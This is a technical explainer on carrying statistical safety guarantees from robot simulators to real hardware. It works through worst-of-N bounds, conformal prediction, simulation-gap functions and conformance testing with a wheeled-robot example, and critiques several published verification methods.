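# Bounding the gap between simulation and reality so that statistical guarantees carry over

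## What does a guarantee obtained in simulation say, and what is missing before it applies to the real system?

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot would move and what its sensors would register. Engineers test robots and driverless cars in simulators because real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. A simulated crash does no damage, and current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes. But no simulator is exact. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does, whether in dynamics, sensor data or the mix of situations the system meets.

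This work is part of controller verification, which *Reliable Controller Synthesis* (Akella, 2023) describes as determining whether a controller steers its system to the desired behaviour despite the variety of environments it might face. A finite number of simulated runs can yield a statistical guarantee that a failure probability or an average score lies within a bound, with a stated confidence. This guarantee applies to the simulator, and extending it to the real system requires information that more simulation cannot provide.

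### A wheeled robot that must reach a goal

Take a small wheeled robot on a floor 2 metres by 1.2 metres, with a few boxes in its way. The set-up adapts one from Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, who simulated robots of the Robotarium, a testbed that researchers operate remotely. The simulator tracks the robot's position (x, y) and heading θ. Given a forward speed v and a turning rate ω, it computes the motion from three equations:

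ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = ω

The policy, or controller, is the rule that maps the robot's observations to v and ω. It may be a neural network or a few lines of hand-written code. Each run starts at a random position with a random goal and lasts 30 seconds.

A specification is a precise requirement on a whole run. Here the robot must always stay at least 0.15 m from every box and must at some moment come within 0.1 m of its goal. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, expresses this as

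always[0,30] (d_box ≥ 0.15) and eventually[0,30] (d_goal ≤ 0.1)

where d_box is the distance to the nearest box and d_goal the distance to the goal. The same formula yields a robustness value ρ, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies the specification (positive) or violates it (negative). "Always" takes the smallest margin over the 30 seconds, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of the two results:

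ρ = min{ min over t of (d_box(t) − 0.15), max over t of (0.1 − d_goal(t)) }

A run that passes 0.22 m from the nearest box and gets within 0.04 m of the goal has margins of 0.07 and 0.06, so ρ = 0.06. A run that comes within 0.02 m of the goal but passes 0.12 m from a box has ρ = −0.03 and counts as a failure, even though it hit no box.

Engineers often state requirements for one component at a time, as contracts. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a contract as an assumption formula and a guarantee formula. A run satisfies the contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, and the contract's probability is the probability that a random run does so. For the robot's steering component, the assumption might be that the distance sensor never errs by more than 3 cm, and the guarantee that the robot keeps its 0.15 m clearance. Under this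 definition, a run with a larger sensor error satisfies the contract even if the robot hits something. Suppose the sensor stays within tolerance in 600 of 1,000 runs, and the robot comes too close to a box in 30 of those 600. The contract holds in 97% of all runs, but in only 95% of the runs where its assumption was true. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by drawing only inputs that satisfy the assumption, and then requiring the output property to hold with a stated probability.

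### The worst of 299 runs

The simplest guarantee from simulation uses only the lowest robustness value from a set of runs. Suppose we run a fixed policy N times in the simulator, with independently drawn starts and goals, and the lowest value is s. Then, with confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new simulated run will have a robustness value of at least s with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof is short. Let t be the score that a fraction ε of all possible simulated runs fall below. The statement is false only if s lies above t, because only then do more than ε of the runs fall below s. Since s is the smallest of the N scores, it lies above t only if every one of the N runs does. One run lands above t with probability 1 − ε, and N independent runs all do so with probability (1 − ε)^N. (If several runs can tie at exactly the same score, the equality becomes an inequality in the safe direction.)

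There are two probabilities here. The failure probability ε concerns the next run. The confidence concerns the batch of N runs already made, which may have been luckier than usual. For a desired confidence γ, solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the ratio is 298.07, so 299 runs suffice. If the worst of the 299 scored 0.06, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of simulated runs succeed with at least 6 cm to spare on both margins.

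The formula does not depend on the number of robots, boxes or neural-network weights. Akella and colleagues checked this with three simulated robots that had to reach their goals without coming too close to one another. They chose ε = 0.0275 at a confidence of 99.9999%, which requires 496 runs, and made 500. The worst score was 0.0103. Of 20,000 fresh simulated runs, 0.13% scored lower, well below the permitted 2.75%. In 50 repetitions of the whole procedure, this share never exceeded 1.14%, and with six robots it never exceeded 1.46%. One of the three-robot repetitions produced a worst score of −2.26. The resulting bound was valid but useless, because a run can score above −2.26 and still fail. None of these checks tested the bound on real robots.

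An engineer could skip the simulator for a robot this small and make 299 real runs, which would take about two and a half hours of driving plus the time to reset the floor. By the same formula, a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a failure to show a failure rate below one per hundred million miles.

### The conformal quantile

Conformal prediction reaches a similar bound by ranking. If K calibration runs and one future run are independent and from the same distribution, the future run is equally likely to hold any of the K + 1 ranks. So if C is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of the K calibration scores, the future score is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. Lindemann and colleagues use the negative of the robustness value as the score, so that a small C means a safe run. For δ = 0.01, the rule needs only 99 runs and returns the worst of them. It needs a third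 of the 299 runs because its guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over many repetitions of calibration and test together. For a particular batch of 99 runs, the worst-of-N formula gives a confidence of only 1 − 0.99^99, or 63%, that at least 99% of future runs will do at least as well as the worst in the batch. An engineer who calibrates once and then deploys a fleet therefore has reason to prefer the larger sample.

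### From worst score to cost, quantile and failure rate

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) develops these bounds more fully. It treats the simulator as an elaborate random number generator that produces one cost per run, and bounds several summaries of that cost with a chosen error rate δ.

The value at risk at level τ is the cost that a fraction τ of runs do not exceed. Their bound is the k-th smallest of the n costs, where k is the lowest index for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability τ is at most k − 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. With 299 runs, τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is again the cost of the worst run. With 1,000 runs, it is the fifth-highest cost, so it does not depend on how high the four worst costs are.

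If k of n runs fail, the failure probability bound is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least δ. With 299 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.0% if no run fails and 1.6% if one does. The bound therefore remains useful after a single collision, unlike one based on the worst score.

Bounding the expected cost also requires a known upper limit on the cost, because the samples could miss a rare, very large cost that raises the true average by any amount. The bound is the sample average after moving a weight g = √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the lowest-cost runs to that limit. For 299 runs and δ = 0.05, g is 0.071. If the robot takes 12 seconds on average to reach the goal, its fastest 7% of runs average 8 seconds, and no run can exceed 30 seconds, the bound is 12 + 0.071 × (30 − 8), or about 13.6 seconds.

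All of this holds for a policy chosen before the runs. An engineer who tests 20 policies and keeps the one with the best bound has partly selected for luck. Vincent and colleagues show that, in the worst case, 95% confidence for each policy falls to 0.95^20, or 36%, for the chosen policy. Their correction requires higher confidence for each policy, which for the robot would mean 594 runs per policy instead of 299. They tested it on a simulated robot hand turning an egg of uncertain mass and friction. With 20 candidate plans, the uncorrected bound fell short of its stated 80% confidence, while the corrected bound met it.

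They address real hardware mostly by assumption. The first of their two foundational assumptions is that the simulator exactly represents the random dynamics met in execution, along with the uncertainty about starting conditions and parameters. They concede that their assumptions "will never exactly hold in practice". Every experiment ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and in the main tests of the bounds the only randomness came from the starting state. They note that the "simulation" can also be a physical robot that repeats the task. The bound then applies to that robot under those test conditions, and one must still assume that deployment resembles the test.

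### Sampling error and model error

Let p_sim be the true failure probability in the simulator, p_real the one on the real floor, and p̂ the failure rate counted in the simulated runs. Then

p_real − p̂ = (p_sim − p̂) + (p_real − p_sim)

The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from running finitely many tests and shrinks with more simulation. The second bracket is model error, which comes from the simulator being wrong and does not depend on the number of tests, N.

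Suppose the robot fails in 0.2% of simulated runs and in 3% of real ones, because the real floor is dusty and the wheels slip. The engineer knows neither figure. The table gives the 95% upper bound on failure probability for typical counts. The last column adds a shift radius of 2.8 percentage points, which is an assumed upper limit on the distance between the simulated and real distributions.

| Simulated runs | Failures | Upper bound, simulator only | Upper bound with shift radius |
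|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.29% | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.21% | 3.0% |

After a million runs, the engineer knows the simulator's failure rate almost exactly, but the robot's real failure rate of 3% is fourteen times as high. The bound from 50 runs does cover the real rate, but only because it is loose. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a more precise bound on the simulated quantity leaves less slack for a shift between simulation and reality.

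The last column follows their robust version of the bound, which assumes that the probability of a cost below any given value is at most α higher in simulation than in reality. For failure probabilities, the result is the old bound plus α. For quantiles, the engineer must verify level τ + α in the simulator to claim level τ in reality. With α = 0.005, a 99% claim needs 598 runs instead of 299. With α = 0.01 or more, no number of simulated runs supports a 99% claim.

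So whether the guarantee applies to the real system depends on α. Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing α from past experience or estimating it by comparing simulated with real runs, and they acknowledge that it may be hard to specify precisely. Using real runs also adds sampling error. By the formula for g above, 50 real runs leave an uncertainty of 0.17 in the real distribution at 95% confidence, far more than the robot's whole margin.

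### Where the gap arises

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's average score between them. The size of one does not determine the size of the other. A cautious policy can succeed in the real environment even if the simulator models the floor's friction incorrectly. A policy trained in simulation can also exploit a modelling error and score well only there. A guarantee therefore has to bound the performance gap for the specific policy the engineer will deploy.

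The equations above for the robot's dynamics leave out wheel slip. Aljalbout and colleagues list surface variation, friction and debris among the disturbances that ground robots meet and that simulators typically ignore or replace with simple random noise. They also list motors that lag behind their commands and batteries whose voltage drops under load. Some of these errors are wrong parameter values, which measurement can correct. Others are missing mechanisms, such as slip, which no choice of parameter values can add to the model. Small errors also accumulate. A heading error of one degree, left uncorrected over two metres, displaces the robot by 3.5 cm, more than half of the 6 cm margin in the worst of the 299 runs.

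Sensors add a separate error, because simulated noise often has a fixed spread, while the error of a real depth sensor varies with range, surface and motion. If a glossy box returns a weak signal and looks farther away than it is, even a correct policy will steer too close to it.

A difference in the mix of situations can break a guarantee even when the simulated physics and sensors are perfect. Suppose the robot fails in 0.1% of runs across open floor and 5% of runs through a narrow passage. If 2% of simulated runs but 30% of real ones involve a passage, the failure rate is about 0.2% in simulation and 1.6% in reality. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists the same three sources and adds a fourth, a success test that accepts simulated runs that would not count as successes in reality.

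### What can close the argument

One kind of extra information is a bound on the gap between simulation and reality. If engineers can show that the real robot always stays within 4 cm of its simulated path, then its distances to fixed boxes and to the goal change by at most 4 cm, and a robustness value of 0.06 in simulation means at least 0.02 in reality. The bound may instead limit the error of a single simulated step, the error of a sensor, or the distance between two probability distributions, as α does. A second kind is a set of paired tests, which run the same policy in the same situation in reality and in simulation to estimate the simulator's bias directly. The third is an assumption that the real robot behaves like one drawn at random from a family of simulators with varied friction, delay and lighting. Results across the family are then evidence about the real robot. Simulation cannot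 confirm this assumption, and a family that leaves out wheel slip does not cover a dusty floor.

The first two kinds need real runs, which are scarce, and one run cannot serve every purpose. *Physical AI* points out that trajectories used to fit a simulator cannot show that the fit is accurate, and that trials used to select a policy cannot certify it. If an engineer has 60 real runs of the wheeled robot and uses 40 to tune the simulator's friction, 20 are left to measure the gap.

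## Can the error of one simulated step be measured and added back as a disturbance?

A 30-second run on a real robot tests the whole specification only once, but it contains 300 steps of a tenth of a second, and an engineer can compare each step with the simulator's prediction. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, built a verification method on such comparisons. They measured the distance between the robot's real and predicted states after one step, took the largest error they found, and added random disturbances of up to that size to every step of the simulation. If a controller passed its tests in this simulation, they ran it on the hardware. They tried the method on the Robotarium's wheeled robots and on a four-legged robot.

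### Comparing one step on two different systems

The model for both machines is the unicycle, the three equations in x, y and θ that describe the wheeled robot above. A quadruped has many more state variables, so comparing it with the model requires two maps. M_x reduces the real robot's full state to its position and heading. M_u turns a model command, which is a forward speed and a turning rate, into commands the real machine can execute. Robotarium robots accept speeds and turning rates directly, so M_u leaves their commands unchanged. For the quadruped, M_u is an existing walking controller that runs 1,000 times a second. The quadruped's model takes one step every 0.1 seconds, so each model step spans 100 steps of the controller.

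For a real state x and a command u, the one-step error is

e(x, u) = ‖ M_x(real state after one model step) − f(M_x(x), u) ‖

where f is the model. Akella and colleagues define the simulation-to-reality gap as a number Λ at least as large as e(x, u) for every state and every command. Nobody can check infinitely many pairs, so they draw N pairs at random and use the largest error among them, Λ_N.

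### The largest of 600 errors

The guarantee for Λ_N comes from scenario optimisation, a technique that replaces infinitely many constraints with N randomly drawn ones. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, set out the general result. If a convex problem has d unknowns, the probability that its sampled solution violates more than a fraction ε of all constraints is at most

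Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i)

Here the only unknown is the size of the gap, so d = 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N. This is the same worst-of-N bound, applied to errors instead of robustness values. An engineer who fits a more detailed description of the gap needs the full sum. With six unknown coefficients instead of one, a 99.5% bound at 95% confidence needs roughly 2,100 measurements instead of 598.

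To sample the pairs, Akella and colleagues sent the robot to a random point, recorded its state once it came within 0.1 m of that point, and then applied a random constant command. They held the command for 50 steps on the Robotarium and for one second on the quadruped, so that the robot would start its next trip from a new place and successive measurements would be close to independent.

The Robotarium test used 600 measurements, and the largest error was 0.198. Therefore, with 95% confidence, a new pair drawn in the same way has at least a 99.5% probability of an error no greater than 0.198. The 99.5th percentile of the full set of 2,400 measurements was indeed below 0.198. The quadruped test used 100 measurements, which support a 97% bound at the same confidence, but there was no larger set to check it against.

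The 0.198 error combines metres and radians in one norm. A Robotarium robot limited to 0.2 m/s moves at most 0.0066 m in a 0.033-second step, so unless the position measurement jumped, nearly all of the error must be in the heading. The largest commanded turn in one step is 0.10 radians. An error of almost twice that would arise if the robot were still turning one way at full rate when it was commanded to turn the other way. Delay would then explain most of the gap.

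### Testing the controller in the enlarged simulator

The enlarged simulator adds a random vector d to every step:

next state = f(state, command) + d, with d drawn uniformly from all vectors of length at most Λ_N

Akella and colleagues tested controllers in this simulator on random layouts. The Robotarium scenarios had ten fixed obstacles, three possible goals and three other moving robots. The quadruped scenarios had five obstacles and one goal. A run scored −1 if the robot crashed, and otherwise the distance it travelled along the shortest feasible path within 200 steps. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each machine before finding one that met a 99% bound at 95% confidence. The text gives 500 scenarios per test and a figure caption gives 300, but either is enough for that bound. Choosing among ten candidates weakens the stated confidence, as Vincent and colleagues showed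 for policy selection. Akella and colleagues also ran each final controller in another 20,000 simulated scenarios, which mostly resolves this problem, at least for the simulator.

The disturbance as printed is hard to reconcile with these successes. A vector drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.198 would shift the simulated Robotarium robot by about 12 cm on average in each step, while the robot can drive less than 1 cm in that time. Few controllers could avoid ten obstacles under such disturbances, so the simulation presumably scaled position and heading differently, though Akella and colleagues do not give a scaling. Separate bounds for each state variable would avoid this ambiguity.

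In hardware tests, the Robotarium robot completed 40 of 40 randomised runs and the quadruped 10 of 10, without retuning. By the worst-of-N formula, these runs alone give lower bounds of about 93% and 74% on the success rates at 95% confidence, short of the 99% bound from the simulator. Any confidence beyond that depends on the argument connecting the enlarged simulator to the robot.

### Which parts of the argument have a proof

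Akella and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Λ_N exceeds the one-step error of a newly drawn pair. The real robot's next state therefore lies, with the same probability, in the set of next states that the enlarged model can produce. The worst-of-N bound applies to runs of the enlarged simulator, but they do not prove a success rate for the real robot. They write that a controller that does well in the enlarged simulator "should likely have a high probability" of safe behaviour on hardware. They are less careful in the abstract, where they promise an arbitrarily high probability of safe behaviour on the hardware itself.

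A complete proof would have to show that the controller satisfies the specification under every sequence of disturbances no larger than Λ_N, and that the real one-step error stays below Λ_N at every step of the run. The real errors would then form one of those sequences, so the real run would satisfy the specification. If the error bound could fail at step k with probability at most ε_k, the real run would violate the specification with probability at most the sum of all the ε_k. The experiments fall short of such a proof in three ways.

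### Two hundred steps at 0.5% each

A per-step failure probability of 0.5% adds up over a run. For a 200-step run, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure is 200 × 0.005 = 1, which does not rule out the error exceeding 0.198 at some point in every run. The bound holds however the errors at different steps depend on one another. For the quadruped, at 3% per step, it reaches 1 after 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds of walking.

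The robot may still avoid crashing, since one unusually large error may do no harm. The union bound may also be far from the true probability. If errors at different steps were independent, 37% of 200-step runs would stay within the error bound at every step, but as many as 99.5% would if all the large errors fell in the same few runs. We cannot use the measurements to distinguish these cases, because Akella and colleagues deliberately took them far enough apart to be independent.

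A smaller ε requires more measurements. To keep the total failure probability over 200 steps to at most 1%, each step may fail with probability at most 0.00005, and showing this takes about 60,000 measurements with no error above the bound. At ten seconds per measurement, the robot would have to drive nonstop for about a week.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) faces the same obstacle with conformal bounds, and overcomes it with either a union bound or a conformal method designed for time series. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) avoid summing over the steps by recording only the largest deviation in each run. A single score then covers all the steps, but a run of 300 steps provides only one data point instead of 300. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal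 Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) adjusts the error margin while the robot operates, but guarantees multi-step coverage only as a long-run average, so the misses can cluster in one run.

### The states that the controller visits

The 99.5% applies to states and commands drawn by the measuring procedure, but a controller produces a different mix. Suppose sharp turns at full speed make up 2% of the measurements and account for all the errors above the bound. An overall rate of 0.5% then means that one in four of these turns exceeds the bound. If the controller spends 30% of its steps in such turns around obstacles, 7.5% of its steps exceed the bound. In general, if the controller visits no kind of situation more than c times as often as the measuring procedure does, the per-step failure probability is at most cε. In this example c is 15, but the experiments give no value for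 c.

Another complication for the quadruped is that M_x discards the positions of its legs. From the same position and heading, the robot can respond differently to the same command, depending on which feet are on the ground. The measurements average over the leg positions that occur when the robot arrives at a random point, but a controller that keeps changing direction may produce others.

### Random pushes and steady drift

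Real errors often point the same way at every step, while uniformly drawn disturbances largely cancel. If the wheeled robot on its dusty floor slips 2 mm to the left every tenth of a second, it will be 60 cm off course after 30 seconds unless something corrects it. Random sideways pushes of up to 2 mm in either direction typically add up to a displacement of only 2 cm over the same 300 steps. Both kinds of error satisfy the one-step bound, but the enlarged simulator would almost never generate the 60 cm drift. A controller that observes the robot's true position can steer against the slip, but one that estimates position by counting wheel turns cannot detect it.

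The remedy is to design for the worst disturbance within the bound instead of a random one. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) do this for a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. They also address accumulation and the shift in visited states. Their bound on the one-step error varies with the state and command, and gives more weight to measurements made near the planned states and commands. They compute a tube around the planned path that contains the robot for every disturbance within the bound, and keep the whole tube clear of obstacles. The failure probabilities of the steps still add up, and each includes terms for the distance between the calibration data and the states met in execution, which is generally unknown. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a car and a quadcopter in simulation.

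### Gap functions and Lipschitz constants

A single error bound for the whole state space is larger than necessary wherever the model is accurate, and any bound from random sampling leaves some fraction ε uncovered. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace the single bound with a simulation-gap function γ_i(x, u), which bounds the one-step error in each state variable i separately, for every state x and command u. Their mathematical model runs in MATLAB, and their "real" data come from the physics simulators PyBullet and Gazebo, which they assume to be close to reality.

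They first choose sample states so that every state is within a distance h of a sample. From each sample, they run one step of both systems under every command in a finite list and record the error. They then fit the lowest function g_i(x, u), from a family such as polynomials, that lies on or above all the recorded errors.

To extend this to states between the samples they use Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Let L_1 be a Lipschitz constant of the true error and L_2 one of the fitted function. For any state x there is a sample x_r within distance h, so

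error(x) ≤ error(x_r) + L_1 h ≤ g_i(x_r) + L_1 h ≤ g_i(x) + (L_1 + L_2) h

The last expression is the gap function, which no longer contains ε. If the fitted bound near some state is 0.003, the constants add up to 0.5 and h is 0.01, the error there is at most 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.008. The bound holds at every state the controller may visit and at every step, so it does not grow over a run.

Sangeerth and colleagues then treat γ as a worst-case disturbance, which also covers steady drift. Their symbolic controller divides the state space into cells, computes which cells the system could enter under any permitted disturbance, and chooses only commands for which all of those cells are acceptable.

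The pendulum's angle had to stay between 0 and 0.2 radians. In PyBullet, a controller designed without the gap function broke this requirement, and one designed with it did not. The plotted runs start from different states, so they don't compare the controllers under the same conditions. The second controller also works from a smaller set of starting states. Reducing h from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest certified error in angle from 0.017 to 0.005 radians per step. In the other case study, a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, hit an obstacle in Gazebo when its controller was designed without accounting for the gap, and reached its target when the design accounted for it.

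### How certain a Lipschitz constant can be

Sangeerth and colleagues describe the result as having "100% correctness guarantees". The theorem holds with certainty if the Lipschitz constants are correct, but the paper estimates the constant of the true error from a finite number of simulator steps. A Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the space, so an incomplete sample can give a lower bound on it but not an upper bound, as *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains.

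The Lipschitz constant is usually estimated statistically. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) draws many pairs of points, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits these maxima with an extreme-value distribution, which describes how the largest values in samples behave. The fitted distribution has an upper limit, and adding a margin to that limit gives a number that exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability, provided that the fitted distribution is right. A "100%" guarantee that uses an estimated constant therefore cannot be more certain than the estimate. Contact is a particular difficulty because the error can jump, for example when a wheel crosses the edge of a strip of tape, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

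The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Samari and colleagues point out. The Turtlebot's state space is 10 m by 10 m by a full turn, and the stated h is 0.0087. By volume alone, covering that space takes at least 228 million sample states. Testing 441 commands at each state would take 100 billion simulator steps. Collecting the data and solving the optimisation took 7.3 hours on one computer, which is far too short for Gazebo to run that many steps, so the samples probably covered only part of the space. This would be reasonable for a robot that behaves the same everywhere on a flat floor, but the guarantee would then depend on that symmetry as well as on the Lipschitz constants.

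### A neural network as the gap function

A polynomial of the wrong shape can lie far above the true error in most places. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) instead fits a neural network, constraining its Lipschitz constant to stay below a chosen value during training. It also samples the commands from a continuous range, which adds a second distance to the padding.

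Their main example is a robot in Gazebo with Mecanum wheels, which let it move sideways. The network's bound on the error along one axis reached 0.11 m per step. The network was allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10, and samples were about 0.01 apart in both state and command, so the padding comes to about 0.20 m. Most of the certified gap therefore comes from how steep the network is allowed to be, rather than from measured disagreement between the two systems. A flatter network would need less padding but might follow the errors less closely. The procedure took about a day and a half. As with the Turtlebot, the robot collided when the controller ignored the gap and completed its run successfully when the controller accounted for it.

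### When the simulator is itself random

Both of these methods assume that the simulator gives the same result each time it starts from the same state. That assumption fails when Gazebo includes random sensor and motor errors. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran the older Turtlebot controller 1,000 times from one starting state. It collided 44 times, even though its guarantee, which assumed a deterministic simulator, had been described as 100% correct.

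Their new gap function bounds the difference between the model's step and the simulator's average step. They estimate each average from 1,000 repetitions. By Chebyshev's inequality, the mean of n repetitions differs from the true mean by more than δ with probability at most (variance)/(δ²n). The confidence term β₁ covers this error at the sampled states, and β₂ covers it at the states in between. Adding both terms over the three state variables gives 4.05%, so the stated guarantee is 95.95%.

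That figure does not follow from the paper's constants. A variance bound of 0.007, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 repetitions give β₁ = 0.07 for the first state variable, not the paper's 0.0028. Recalculating all the terms this way lowers the guarantee to 57%. The proof also wrongly treats the worst probability for any one state and command as if it covered all of them together, although Chebyshev's inequality applies to only one state and one command at a time. Even with β₁ = 0.0028, a union bound over the 441 commands at a single state exceeds 1.

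The guarantee also covers only the average. An average path can stay far from an obstacle while some individual runs hit it. When the dynamics are nonlinear, applying the model repeatedly to the average state does not generally give the average state several steps later. In the experiment, the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state. That result alone puts the collision rate from that state in Gazebo below 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is better evidence than the theorem provides. Sangeerth and colleagues leave a guarantee for individual trajectories to future work.

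### Bounds larger than the step

The certified errors are large compared with how far each robot can move in one step.

| Study | System compared with the model | Step | Farthest the model can drive in a step | Certified error per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues, 2022 | Real Robotarium robot | 0.033 s | 0.0066 m | 0.198 (metres and radians combined) |
| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2024 | Turtlebot in Gazebo | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | about 0.06 m per axis |
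| Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025 | Mecanum robot in Gazebo | 0.3 s | 0.3 m per axis | up to about 0.31 m on one axis |
| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2026 | Turtlebot in Gazebo | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | about 0.11 m per axis, for the average step |

If the Turtlebot in Gazebo obeys the same speed limit as the model, their positions can differ by at most 0.02 m after one step. This bound, from the speed limit alone, is tighter than either certified bound. A worst-case disturbance of 0.06 m per step would push the robot backwards faster than it can drive forwards, so no controller could guarantee that it arrives. Since the toolbox returned controllers, the design presumably used values other than the printed ones.

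### From the simulator to the floor

In all three studies of gap functions, a further error separates the better simulator from the real robot. For each state variable,

|real − model| ≤ |real − simulator| + γ_i

and the experiments measure only what goes into γ_i. Sangeerth and colleagues stated in 2024 that the controller carries over if the simulator closely resembles the real environment, and the later papers repeat the condition. The 2025 and 2026 papers name measurements on real systems as future work.

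The same mathematics would apply to a real robot, but someone would have to place it at every sample state. For the wheeled robot on its 2 m by 1.2 m floor, even a coarse spacing of h = 0.05 requires at least 28,800 combinations of position and heading for each command. At ten seconds each, measuring these would take 80 hours per command. Samari and colleagues conclude that both random sampling and Lipschitz grids are suited mainly to simulators, where restarting from a chosen state takes almost no effort.

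## If real and simulated runs stay close, does a satisfied specification carry over?

One-step errors add up over a run, and so do the probabilities that the bound on each one fails. An engineer can avoid adding up either by comparing whole runs. The real and simulated robots start from the same place with the same goal and policy, and the engineer records the largest distance between them at any moment. This distance already includes the accumulated error.

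Conformance is closeness of two systems' trajectories when both receive the same input. For systems with random behaviour, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, call two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if

Prob( d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two trajectories and d is the largest distance between them during the run. They prefer this to a divergence between the two distributions, which can be infinite even if the runs never differ by more than a millimetre.

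### Why a margin carries over

Suppose a simulated run has a robustness value of at least c with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and a real run stays within ε of its simulated partner with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

If the robot's position changes by at most ε, its distances to the boxes and the goal also change by at most ε. Taking minima and maxima of these distances cannot enlarge the change, so the robustness value changes by at most ε too. For other specifications, it changes by at most Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant. For example, a requirement on the sum of the distances to two boxes has L = 2.

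The real run can therefore score below c − Lε only if its simulated partner scored below c or the two runs separated by more than ε. By the union bound, one or the other happens with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂, so

Prob( ρ_real ≥ c − Lε ) ≥ 1 − δ₁ − δ₂

If c is larger than Lε, the real robot satisfies the specification with at least this probability.

### The wheeled robot with 59 paired runs

The worst of 299 simulated runs scored 0.06, so with 95% confidence at least 99% of simulated runs score 0.06 or more. Suppose the engineer also makes 59 paired tests, and the largest distance between the real and simulated runs in any pair is 4 cm. By the worst-of-N formula, at least 95% of new pairs stay within 4 cm, also with 95% confidence. If both bounds hold, the real robot succeeds with at least 2 cm to spare in at least 94% of its runs.

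The chances of error in the two estimates add up, just as the failure probabilities do. Each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the final statement is only 90%. Raising both estimates to 97.5% confidence would restore 95% overall, but would take 368 simulated and 72 paired runs. Running more simulations instead avoids the need for extra paired runs. With 688 simulated runs, the first estimate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the original 59 pairs are enough for 95% overall. More simulated runs can also shrink δ₁, but only more real runs can shrink δ₂, which limits how low a failure rate the method can prove.

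If all 59 real runs satisfied the specification, they show a success rate of at least 95% at 95% confidence without any simulator. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) likewise acknowledge that the real trajectories their method uses to measure the gap could measure the real risk directly. Conformance is more useful when there are many specifications, because one bound on the distance covers all of them. Checking 20 specifications directly on real runs, with 95% confidence in all 20 results together, would take 117 runs instead of 59.

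### Estimating ε from pairs

Qin and colleagues estimate ε by conformal prediction, using the distance between the two runs in a pair as the score. For δ = 0.05, 19 pairs suffice, and ε is the largest of their distances. As with robustness values, the 95% guarantee holds only on average over repeated calibrations. The probability that a single batch of 19 gives an ε that covers at least 95% of new pairs is 62%. Qin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant whenever the conformal estimate is at most ε, but one batch cannot establish this because its estimate may be too low.

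The paired runs share a starting state but not their random noise, so the noise of both systems counts towards the distance. If a real robot's path varies by 3 cm when it repeats a run, even a perfect simulator with independent noise would show a gap of about 3 cm. Two simulators can use the same random numbers, which usually gives a smaller ε, but Cleaveland and colleagues note that this may be impossible between a simulator and a real system. The transfer proof holds whether or not the paired runs share noise.

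Delay also increases ε. A real robot that follows the simulated path half a second late at 0.2 m/s is up to 10 cm from the simulated robot at any given moment, although both clear the fixed boxes by the same distance. The Skorokhod metric allows for delay by stretching the time axis of one run and counting the stretch as part of the distance. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, using this metric lowered ε only from 0.71 to 0.66.

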